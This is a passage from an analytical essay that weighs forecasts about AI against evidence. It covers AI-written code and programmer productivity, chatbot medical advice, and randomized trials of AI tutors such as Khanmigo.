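Amodei's forecast was far too high if he meant all code, and at least several months too early if he meant merged code at Anthropic. Redwood Research suggests reading it as roughly a 65% chance that AI's share would reach 90% within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. But he was right that the share would rise, and a forecaster who had expected it to stay below 10% at Anthropic would have been much further off.

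Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would be a poor guide to how much more work gets done, because AI makes code so easy to produce that people use it to write things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the company's code.

### More code, and a little more software

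Two studies from 2026 followed the code further. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 programmers. They looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that go away and work alone. They compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. These are their estimates for someone who adopts all three kinds:

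| Stage | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases, meaning finished versions for people to use | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, fit it together and decide that it is ready, and those jobs have not sped up as much. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value of zero means that neither can replace the other at all, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25 for AI's output and human effort. If AI's output A and human effort H count equally (an assumption for illustration), the formula for what comes out of a stage is

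$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises Y by 21%, while making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because H hasn't changed. To get more out of the stage, a firm would need more reviewers, or tools good enough to take over some of the reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on three of the four marketplaces they examined, including Apple's and Google's, but use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The tools were not assigned at random, so part of the measured effect could come from programmers adopting them just as they got busy.

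A study by He and colleagues followed a company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company put no limit on their spending on AI tools. By April 2026 active programmers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month each, up from 21.2 in early 2025. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute only a 46% increase to AI, and two stricter methods give smaller and less certain effects.

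The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this encourages it. The estimated gain was 44% in newer projects but only 12% in those begun before 2022, and the 12% could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which the programmers worked on old and very large projects.

The extra code still needed checking. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not later have to undo a larger proportion of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. They also could not measure the extra code's value to the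 company or its customers.

### Agents in the workforce

These studies are also the best evidence on a forecast Sam Altman made in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*. He wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". The forecast has a date, but "may" and "first" make it very hard to get wrong, because a single agent at a single firm would arguably fulfill it.

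On that reading he was right. Programmers at the company studied by He and colleagues were using Claude Code from July 2025, and AI-written pull requests rose fastest there after a new model came out in November. A stricter reading would require a material change in the output of companies generally by December 2025, and the evidence for that is poor. Even that company, which was well placed to benefit, did not double its pull requests until April 2026, and the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found is for individual programmers who adopted every kind of tool. Outside programming, the Faster, Please! newsletter still described companies in May 2026 as unsure whether to trust agents with their work. The forecast was roughly on time for software but probably an overestimate for companies in general.

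### Legal documents and medical advice

Altman had made an earlier forecast in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, writing that within five years "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice". Whether the programs "can think" depends on what counts as thinking, but the rest, taken literally, came true early. Anyone can give a chatbot a contract and ask what it means. GPT-4's bar exam result in 2023 was decent evidence of ability, although an exam doesn't measure how often the program will miss a clause that matters. Chatbots also give medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month.

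Bean and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, ran a randomized trial to test whether the advice helps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which somebody falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be responsible. The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the British public what they would do and which conditions they suspected. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

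| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models succeeded about a quarter less often when a person asked the questions, and roughly half of the remaining successes were not reflected in the person's answer. People in the comparison group did better at naming a condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ clearly in choosing what to do. Only about 43% of all responses were right.

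The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms. A doctor would ask about these, but the models often didn't. The models also suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were not good at picking out the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

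The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. All three models date from 2024, so the trial is weak evidence about the chatbots people were using when Altman's five years ended. Newer models may well ask better questions. His forecast was right about ability and take-up. He did not claim that the advice would make patients better off, though many readers would have assumed it.

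Exam scores would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions from medical exams about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results.

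## The forecast of a personal tutor for every student

People in the medical trial often failed to tell the chatbot about important symptoms. Students have a similar difficulty with AI tutors, since a tutor that waits for questions does little to help someone who doesn't know what to ask. Forecasts of a personal tutor for every student, which began long before language models, have mostly concentrated on what the tutor could do and less on how students would use it.

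### Suppes and the Aristotle forecast

In *The Uses of Computers in Education* (1966), Patrick Suppes predicted that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have a tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle", Alexander the Great's tutor. Suppes ran a Stanford laboratory that taught children arithmetic by computer. He set it up with IBM's help in 1963, according to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*.

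At an elementary school a few miles away, each of eight classrooms had a teletype, a kind of typewriter connected to the laboratory's computer by telephone. Each child spent five to ten minutes a day at it, usually on 20 exercises. The exercises had five levels of difficulty. A child who got more than 80% right moved up a level the next day, and one who got fewer than 60% right moved down. In one six-day drill, the average share of correct answers rose from 53% to more than 90%, and the time the children took fell by more than half. Suppes measured the children on the same kinds of problem they were practising, so these gains are weak evidence about their arithmetic in general.

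Teaching by teletype fell far short of a tutor like Aristotle. Suppes distinguished drills from tutorial programs, which introduce new ideas, and from dialogue systems, which let students ask their own questions. Only elementary prototypes of dialogue systems existed. A working system would have to identify exactly what a student was asking and, for young children, recognize speech. It would also have to be dependable, which Suppes thought mattered as much in schools as in airplanes.

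He had picked the right problems, but it took more than fifty years for language models and speech recognizers to handle questions and speech fairly well. His forecast was a severe overestimate, and it failed at the first step because computers did not have the abilities he predicted when he expected them to.

### Bloom's two standard deviations

Suppes did not say how much a personal tutor would raise students' scores. Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, supplied the figure that later forecasters adopted. Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, was reporting experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children in grades four, five and eight to one of three kinds of teaching, for 11 lessons over three weeks:

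| Group | Teaching | Average final score, compared with the ordinary class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class | About 30 students and one teacher | – |
| Mastery learning | The same, plus regular tests with feedback and correction | About 1 SD higher |
| Tutoring | A tutor for each student, or for two or three, plus the same tests and correction | About 2 SD higher |

Sigma is the usual symbol for a standard deviation, and a gain of two standard deviations takes an average student past 98% of the ordinary class. The "problem" in Bloom's title was that tutoring cost too much to give to everyone. He wanted researchers to find ways of teaching whole classes that worked as well as tutoring, and he was not forecasting a machine tutor.

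Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* reexamined the two dissertations and found the experiments small but well designed. Their result is hard to apply to schooling in general, though. The children learned probability or mapmaking, chosen because they knew nothing about either, and then took a test on exactly that material. Large gains are much easier to produce when students start from zero. A 1982 review by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found that tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 SD on narrow tests that researchers had written, but only 0.27 SD on standardized tests.

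The tutored children also got more than tutoring. Those who did badly on a quiz received feedback and took another, which gave them about an hour more instruction a week than the ordinary class. The mastery-learning group, which had feedback and retests but no tutor, gained about 1.1 SD. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD for the tutoring, close to the 0.84 SD in the 1982 review. The tutors also had special training, and their sessions replaced the children's lessons, whereas most tutoring supplements them.

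Other reviews give much lower figures. Education Next reports an average effect of 0.33 SD in the 1982 review, where only one of 65 studies reached 2 SD, and 0.37 SD in a 2020 review of 96 studies, where none reached 2 SD. AEFP's handbook chapter on tutoring cites an average of about 0.29 SD across 96 randomized trials. In *What impacts should we expect from tutoring at scale?* (2026), Kraft, Schueler and Falken analysed 265 trials and found that effects were only a third to a half as large in the studies that most resembled big American programmes aiming to raise standardized test scores.

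An effect of 0.3 SD is still impressive for education, and would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. But it means a machine could match a typical human tutor in every respect and still fall far short of Bloom's figure.

### GPT-3 and Gates

GPT-3, the first language model that could answer a wide range of questions, revived the idea almost at once. In July 2020, Brennan Colberg declared in a personal blog post, *GPT-3 ⇒ Post-Scarcity Education*, that personalized education had become "post-scarcity" overnight. Colberg had applied for access to GPT-3 only that morning. Colberg argued that if GPT-3 could explain any topic well and answer follow-up questions, somebody just had to connect it to a website. But GPT-3 got too many trivia questions wrong to be dependable enough for that. Colberg also had an unusually keen student in mind. A tutor had once taken Colberg through two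 years of high-school math in about 25 hours, and Colberg imagined students following their curiosity from one explanation to the next.

Bill Gates was more careful than both Colberg and the headlines about his on-stage interview at an education-technology conference in San Diego on 18 April 2023. The headline of NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* gave a deadline of 18 months, and IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates says AI chatbots like ChatGPT can replace human teachers* (2023) went further.

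In the transcript he published, Gates said that over "the next 18 months" AI would come in as "a teacher's aide" and give feedback on writing, and would then improve what schools could do in math. For reading, he expected "a reading research assistant", a tool for people who can already read. He also said that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could", but he gave no date, adding only that "we're not that far". GeekWire came closer to his meaning by reporting that this would happen "eventually".

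Gates also said AI would not immediately help with motivation, which later became a problem for Khan Academy. He had once expected that persistent students, at least, would benefit from unlimited practice online, but such students had turned out to be "a very, very small percentage". He told an audience of people who sell educational technology that over-optimism about it was "constant".

### Khan and Khanmigo

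By then, OpenAI had chosen Khan Academy to show what its technology could do for schools. Chalkbeat reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman approached Sal Khan in the summer of 2022, months before they released ChatGPT, and gave his organization early access to GPT-4. Khan Academy used the model to build Khanmigo, which it launched alongside GPT-4 in 2023.

In his 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Khan said his staff had spent six or seven months turning a general model into a tutor called Khanmigo. They set it up to ask students for the next step instead of giving them the answer. A second AI monitored the conversations, and teachers could read them. An OpenAI researcher suggested having the model work through the problem and decide what to ask in private notes before replying. Khan said this made it dramatically more accurate. In his demonstration, a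 student had multiplied only part of a bracket by minus two. Khanmigo spotted the error and asked the student to explain the step.

Khan told the audience that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". He showed them Bloom's graph, which Bloom had drawn by hand as an illustration, and said he was "pretty convinced" that there was "a chance" of solving the two-sigma problem. At the time, a few thousand people were using Khanmigo. Khan set no deadline, so most of what he said is a vision in the sense used earlier.

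Salman Khan's 2024 book, *Brave New Words*, repeated the prediction. John Bailey and John Warner debated it in *AI Tutors* (2024). Bailey conceded that educators had heard such promises for decades, but he thought this technology was different because books and the internet supply information, while AI can also apply expertise to a student's particular problem. Warner thought the prediction was all hype.

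Khan gave a date for at least one forecast. According to Meyer's *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Khan predicted that AI tools would cut 90% of teachers' administrative work by the end of 2024. A year later he moved the date to 2034.

### Access grew much faster than use

K-12 Dive reports that the number of students using Khanmigo rose from 40,000 in the 2023–24 school year to 700,000 in 2024–25, and that Khan Academy expected more than a million the following year. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said she had not seen a bigger one-year jump in the adoption of any educational technology in her 20 years in the field.

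The word "using" is probably too strong. Khan Academy sells Khanmigo to schools and districts, and outside money paid for some of the growth. Meyer lists a $2 million commitment from a foundation in Palm Beach County, state grants in Indiana, and $25,000 from the Gates Foundation for Newark's schools. User counts therefore reflect how many students could use the tutor more than how many wanted to. In the school experiment by Oreopoulos and Low, almost everyone tried Khanmigo, but students seldom turned to it after making a mistake.

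In April 2026 Khan told Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event" because "they just didn't use it much". He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. DiCerbo said the problem was that an AI can respond only to what students ask, and "students aren't great at asking questions well". Khan Academy looked through its transcripts and found many students typing just "idk" ("I don't know").

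Hobart High School in Indiana was an early adopter of Khanmigo. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher there, liked its encouraging tone, but her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. She no longer uses it in class. The district's superintendent said that students had become much better at asking Khanmigo questions and that it was useful for homework.

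Khan Academy gradually made the tutor harder to ignore. According to Meyer, it began as a small icon in the corner of the page, which was later changed to expand after a second and offer help. In the 2026 redesign, the tutor is active from the start of an exercise and prompts students to explain how they reached an answer. A spokesperson told Chalkbeat that students "were not seeking out Khanmigo's help as much as we had hoped".

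The two men's claims look quite different when each is divided into the four steps. Where a speaker only implied a claim, the table gives the nearest checkable version.

| Step | Gates, April 2023 | Khan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Feedback on writing, then better math, within 18 months: right. A tutor as good as any human, no date: unproven for whole lessons | AI can do what an excellent tutor does: supported for single replies, unproven for whole lessons |
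| Dependable work | Good enough to be a teacher's aide: plausible for comments on drafts, otherwise unproven | Good enough for students to work with alone: unproven, and some students met errors |
| Take-up | AI will arrive in schools, no numbers given: right, but hard to get wrong | Every student on the planet, no date: far from true so far |
| Effect | A meaningful benefit in the technology's first five years, more a hope than a forecast: not due until about 2028 | The biggest transformation in the history of education, with a chance of 2 SD: an overestimate so far |

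Gates's forecast was more accurate than Khan's, mainly because he claimed less. By 2024 Khanmigo was giving students feedback on their essays, as Bailey describes, which is most of what Gates had said would happen by October of that year. Khan was right that a language model could handle a good tutoring exchange. He was wrong mostly about how much students would use it, and DiCerbo herself told Chalkbeat that she was "not seeing the revolution in education" so far.

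### A weak product or weak demand?

In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan objects to how people interpreted his remark and denies having said that AI tutoring failed. He says that the first version did not change learning as much as he had hoped, and he blames its design, which required students to recognize that they needed help and then work out how to ask for it. He also admits that parts of the technology were late. In May 2024 he made a video of a tutor that could see what a student was drawing and talk about it, but models are only now beginning to do this outside a demonstration.

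This is a reasonable account of a first product, but he gives little evidence for it. He writes that Khanmigo worked as intended for students who engaged with it. Those students were probably more motivated than the rest, and he gives no figures for what they learned. The gains in Newark that he cites came from Khan Academy as a whole.

Low engagement also predates the chatbot. Meyer recounts Laurence Holt's criticism that, in a 2022 study, Khan Academy reported an effect of 0.26 SD only after leaving out the 95% of students who had used the program too little. Holt called this "the 5 percent problem." When a later study included far more of the low-use students, the effect almost disappeared. A better chatbot alone can't solve the problem if most students were already ignoring the exercises it was meant to help with.

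In *Does Anyone Really Want Tech-Enabled ‘Personalized Learning’?* (Ferlazzo, 2026), math teacher Michael Pershan says he thinks the trouble is a lack of demand. He points out that the richest families could hire excellent tutors and skip school altogether, yet nearly all of them send their children to classes with other children. Gates did so after spending heavily to promote personalized learning. Pershan argues that most parents care more about whether their children make friends and behave well than about whether they get to calculus early. If so, even perfect software would have limited appeal.

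I find this a convincing argument against replacing school with a machine, but a less convincing explanation of Khanmigo's troubles. Khanmigo was meant to supplement lessons, and Pershan himself says that rich families hire tutors as well as using schools. Some people clearly do want tutoring, since a full-time math tutor whose comment appears with Meyer's essay has a waiting list of a year and a half or more. But the same tutor estimates that teaching math is about 20% of the job, and the rest is building students' confidence and remembering what is going on in their lives. Parents who pay for that may not see a chatbot as a cheaper version of it.

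Meyer, a critic of educational technology, rejects DiCerbo's explanation. He says children are clearly good at asking questions, so the problem is more likely that chatbots are bad at inviting and understanding those questions. He also notes that Khanmigo had early access to GPT-4, Microsoft's backing and the support of public officials, and asks what hope products without these advantages have. A lack of money or publicity is unlikely to explain Khanmigo's failure, though a better design might still succeed.

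Students' use of general chatbots complicates both explanations. Young people tried ChatGPT without needing to be persuaded, and requests for teaching are common there, so they are willing to type questions to a machine. But many of them seem to want something other than a tutor. Musall told Chalkbeat that a few of her most advanced students had used AI to learn new topics, but that more were using it just to find answers. In a Pew survey that Chalkbeat cites, a majority of American teenagers said that cheating with AI was at least somewhat common at their school. Khanmigo withheld the answers that many of these students wanted, while a free chatbot would provide them in seconds.

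General chatbots now have tutoring modes as well. K-12 Dive reports that in July 2025 OpenAI added a Study Mode to ChatGPT that guides students through a problem with questions, and that Google and Anthropic have similar features. Students can turn Study Mode off at any time.

The redesigned Khanmigo should help show which explanation is more accurate. A rise in messages would be weak evidence, because the software now starts the conversation. If Khanmigo's passivity was the main fault, students should give real answers where they used to type "idk", and their test scores should improve. If they mostly dismiss the prompts, Pershan's view will look stronger.

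## What trials of AI tutors found

Khan blamed Khanmigo's design for students' lack of interest, while Pershan blamed a lack of demand for this kind of teaching. Several research teams have now run randomized trials, which can partly settle the question. The results depend heavily on who starts the conversation. Students mostly learned at least as much as they would have otherwise when a teacher, a researcher or the software made sure that tutoring took place, but most seldom asked for help when they had to start the tutoring themselves.

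### Trials in which the tutoring took place

In four trials that Oreopoulos and Low review, students definitely got help from an AI tutor, or from a human tutor with AI support.

| Trial | What the AI did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics undergraduates at Harvard | Taught one lesson | A class with active learning | About twice the learning gain |
| Math at 11 schools in Ghana | Tutored students over WhatsApp in two school sessions a week | Students without the sessions | Gain of about 0.36 SD |
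| Math at five UK secondary schools, 165 students | Drafted messages for a human tutor to check | Human tutors alone | At least as good |
| Math tutoring of American schoolchildren | Suggested replies to human tutors | Tutors without suggestions | Topic mastery up 4 percentage points |

The Harvard result is striking because the AI tutor was compared with good teaching. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave each student one lesson in a well-designed class and one with a tutor built for the course, in random order. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, which reviews earlier research, the students also needed less time with the AI tutor and felt more engaged and motivated. But they took the test straight after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. Harvard physics students are also among the students most willing to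 learn from a screen.

In the British trial, by Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi, students did not know that an AI was involved. When a student's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception, Eedi's platform opened a text chat with a human tutor. The trial randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages or to check and send drafts from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. This is good evidence that a model can write a tutor's messages, but weaker evidence that schools could let the model tutor students unsupervised, since a person was there to catch its mistakes and students may put more effort into replying to a person than to a program.

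Tutor CoPilot, the tool in the American trial, advised human tutors and never talked to students itself. Its advice led the tutors to ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers. Students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. A tool like this could improve human tutoring, but the school would still have to pay the tutors.

Oreopoulos and Low point out that all four trials were short and that none left it to students to start a written conversation with a machine. The trials support the claims that an AI can tutor and that students can learn from it, but they provide little evidence of how many students would choose to use one.

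### Better practice, worse exams

Using an AI may not help students learn if they use it to avoid the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2025 with high-school math students. They randomly gave some students GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, others a restricted version that guided them without giving answers, and the rest no AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions helped students do better on practice problems, and the restricted version helped more. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted version did worse than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the restricted version did about as well as the group without AI.

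The restrictions prevented the harm but did not produce a clear gain. Both tools would have looked successful to anyone judging them by practice scores. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest in the restricted tutor once they realized it would not give them answers. That would fit what Khan Academy saw with Khanmigo, but it is hard to reconcile with how well those students did during practice.

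### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low studied what happens when schools provide an AI tutor and let students decide how much to use it. They believe theirs is the largest and longest experiment of its kind in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were behind in math and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight.

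In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software, such as IXL or Zearn, but no chatbot.

Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of about 30 minutes a week. The timetable allowed for more than two hours, but schools cancelled sessions, used them for tests or pulled students out for other things. Thirty minutes is still far more than students usually do when such software is optional. These are the effects on their math scores:

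| Period | Effect |
|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 SD |
| Second year | 0.08 SD |
| Average per school year | 0.06 SD |
| Second year, calculated for a full year in the sessions | 0.14 SD |

The gains are small and rather uncertain. The first-year effect is indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval for the second year runs from about zero to 0.16 SD. Among students observed in both years, those new to the program in its second year gained more than those who had already spent a year in it. The novelty may have worn off, but Oreopoulos and Low treat this comparison as exploratory because the group was small and not very representative.

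The choice of test may also have helped, because Khan Academy used students' scores on the district's regular math test to choose their exercises, and the same test then measured their progress. Tennessee's state exam has no such link to the software. The researchers registered it in advance as a second main outcome, but their August 2026 paper does not yet include its results.

### Where the 0.14 comes from

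The 0.14 SD figure is not a separate measurement. Students left the remedial sessions when their math improved, and by the final term about two in five of those in the Khan Academy grades had done so. The researchers kept them in the sample. On average, students spent about 61% of their second-year terms in the sessions, so to estimate the effect of a full year the researchers divided the overall effect by that share:

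$$\frac{0.084}{0.61} \approx 0.14$$

The 0.14 figure assumes that students stopped benefiting from the program once they left. If they kept benefiting, it is too high. Dividing by 0.61 also widens the uncertainty, so the true figure could plausibly be from about zero to 0.27.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan says he wants to "anchor on" 0.14 and that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the effect. His point about the comparison group is fair, since it is harder to beat other practice software than to beat nothing. More than a quarter of the students had a special-education designation, and he notes that educational technology has a poor reputation with such students.

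Khan is wrong about how the researchers arrived at 0.14. He says they isolated the students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, but they deliberately avoided this in their main analysis. If Khan Academy helped some students enough to leave, those who remained would be the ones it had helped least, and comparing them with the remaining students in other grades would bias the comparison against Khan Academy. As a check, the researchers also looked at only the students still in the sessions, and the estimated gain per term hardly changed.

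### What students said to Khanmigo

Khan accepts that students seldom used the tutor. The second-year records cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Students made mistakes in 56,362 of these sessions and messaged Khanmigo in 9,362 of those, an average of about 17 sessions per student over the school year. When students wrote to Khanmigo after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

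| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A question about the math, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers may come from cooperative students responding to Khanmigo's short questions. Still, one student asked for an essay about the history of pizza, and students sent an average of only about 24 messages each per year that contained a mathematical question or any reasoning.

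Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from the exercises. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains, averaging 0.005 SD per hour and reaching 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most effectively. Students who mastered more skills improved more on the test. After the researchers controlled for skills mastered, chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with greater improvement.

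This evidence is persuasive but indirect. The chosen grades got new exercises and a chatbot at the same time, and no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The estimated gain per hour is also imprecise enough to be consistent both with Khanmigo adding nothing and with it doubling the usual gain from practice. The records are much better evidence that students rarely used the tutor than that it failed to help when they did.

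They also provide an early test of Khan's explanation. On 29 January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. Students did not become detectably more likely to send it a message, whether or not they had made a mistake, so the extra click had probably not been stopping them. Students still had to type, however, and the fuller redesign reached schools only after the experiment had ended.

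Oreopoulos does not think the technology is the main obstacle. He told Chalkbeat it was "ready to go" for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but most students didn't use it that way. Khan told the same newsletter that the result showed "how much motivation matters". Both agree with Pershan on this point more than the argument over Khanmigo's design suggests.

### How far these effects move a student

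The table shows how far each effect would move a student who starts exactly in the middle, if nobody else's score changed.

| Effect | New position |
|---|---|
| 2 SD, the figure Khan borrowed from Bloom | 98th percentile |
| 0.3 SD, a typical result for human tutoring | 62nd |
| 0.14 SD, a full year of the Tennessee program | 56th |
| 0.08 SD, everyone in the chosen grades, second year | 53rd |

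In a class of 30, Bloom's effect would move this student past nearly everyone who had been ahead, while the Tennessee effect would move the student past one or two classmates. Students in the experiment actually started about two-thirds of a standard deviation below their grade's average, near the 25th percentile. From there, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would move them to about the 30th percentile.

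Even if Khanmigo caused the entire 0.14 SD gain, that would be only 7% of the gain Khan had talked about. The program still looks like a sensible purchase, because the license costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars for an effect of 0.2 to 0.4 SD. The low price depends on the school already having staff and time for remedial sessions, as Hamilton County did. Oreopoulos and Low do not suggest that schools replace human tutors with the program.

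### A reading tutor that many children never opened

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found even lower use in two trials of an AI reading tutor with a total of 355 elementary-school children, more than 80% of them economically disadvantaged. One school district offered the tutor in an after-school program and the other during the school day. Both planned at least two 30-minute sessions a week for between 14 and 31 weeks.

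The researchers randomly assigned each child to work alone or in a small group with a human helper. The helpers were staff in the after-school program and, in the other district, middle-school students who did well in English. All the helpers encouraged the children and dealt with technical problems but did not teach reading.

Of the children left to work alone, 39% in the after-school program and 47% in the other district never logged on. Counting those who never logged on, the children averaged 2.2 minutes a week after school and 5.2 minutes during the school day. The company behind the tutor says children typically need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. In weeks when children used it, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes during the school day. The larger problem was that they used it in only four or five weeks of the whole program.

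The helpers increased average use by about one minute a week in the after-school program and 4.4 minutes in the other district. Children with a helper read 71% and 80% more stories, even though check-ins and discussion took up nearly half of each session. The 71% increase amounted to only one extra story every five weeks, and the 80% increase to only about one a week. Helpers did not make children more likely to log on.

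Reading scores did not improve in either district. This is weak evidence about the AI's teaching, because both groups had the same tutor and neither used it much. Robinson says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

No one knows why the children used the tutor so little. Some may have found it dull, but their teachers may also have given them something else to do. If so, the low use partly reflects the teachers' choices rather than a lack of demand from students. Pershan's argument is about what families want, so it would not explain why a teacher preferred to spend the time on a book.

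Among the children working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers already, and fewer of them received special education. This is a problem for schools that buy AI tutors to help struggling students.

### A tutor that steps in after mistakes

To make help harder to ignore, Oreopoulos and colleagues built NUMI, a math practice program with an AI tutor that responds to mistakes without waiting for a question. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County used it for one class period in March 2026. NUMI randomly gave each student a version with or without the tutor. After a first mistake, students with the tutor went through the problem with it step by step, while the others saw a worked solution.

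The two versions differed only in the AI, so this experiment isolates what the AI adds, which the Khanmigo experiment could not do. NUMI also required some students, chosen at random, to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The researchers hoped this would give students a reason to understand the help, because a student who copied an answer would still have to solve the next problem.

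Under this rule, students with the AI tutor went through an average of 2.3 guided explanations during the first exercise, and 42% of them typed at least one substantive message about the math. After a mistake, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right than students without the tutor. They also needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but it took them almost three minutes longer. (These comparisons are slightly unfair, because the AI also affected which students made mistakes.)

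A week later, the students took a short test without AI. Among those who had worked under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2% of the AI group answered the question based on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of the others. If the tutor had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time. The two groups did equally well on the matching question from a topic they had not practised, so the AI group does not seem to have been better at math to begin with. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the AI made almost no difference to test results.

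Requiring three correct answers in a row did not help on its own either. It raised the share of students who managed this by 29 percentage points but did not improve results a week later. As in the GPT-4 trial, success during practice was a poor measure of what students had learned.

The gap of about three points is encouraging for such a short lesson, since practice itself raised scores by only about four points on a similar question. But the result is very preliminary, because it comes from one class period and a single test question per student, and the researchers singled out this comparison as the cleanest of several. Students with the AI worked more slowly and had less time for the second exercise, which makes the results of that exercise hard to interpret. The experiment shows that software can start a tutoring conversation during a supervised lesson, but students might learn to click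 past it by the tenth lesson.

### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also choose what a student works on next. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The team included Hamsa Bastani, who led the GPT-4 trial. Every student had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

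The algorithm keeps many guesses about each student's starting level, speed of learning and highest achievable level. After each problem, it gives more weight to the guesses that best fit what the student just did. It judges the fit using a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts the student made and how good the student's questions to the chatbot were. A student who asks what a line of code does counts as doing better than one who asks for the answer. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one that should teach the student most, and sets the first problem in it before repeating the process.

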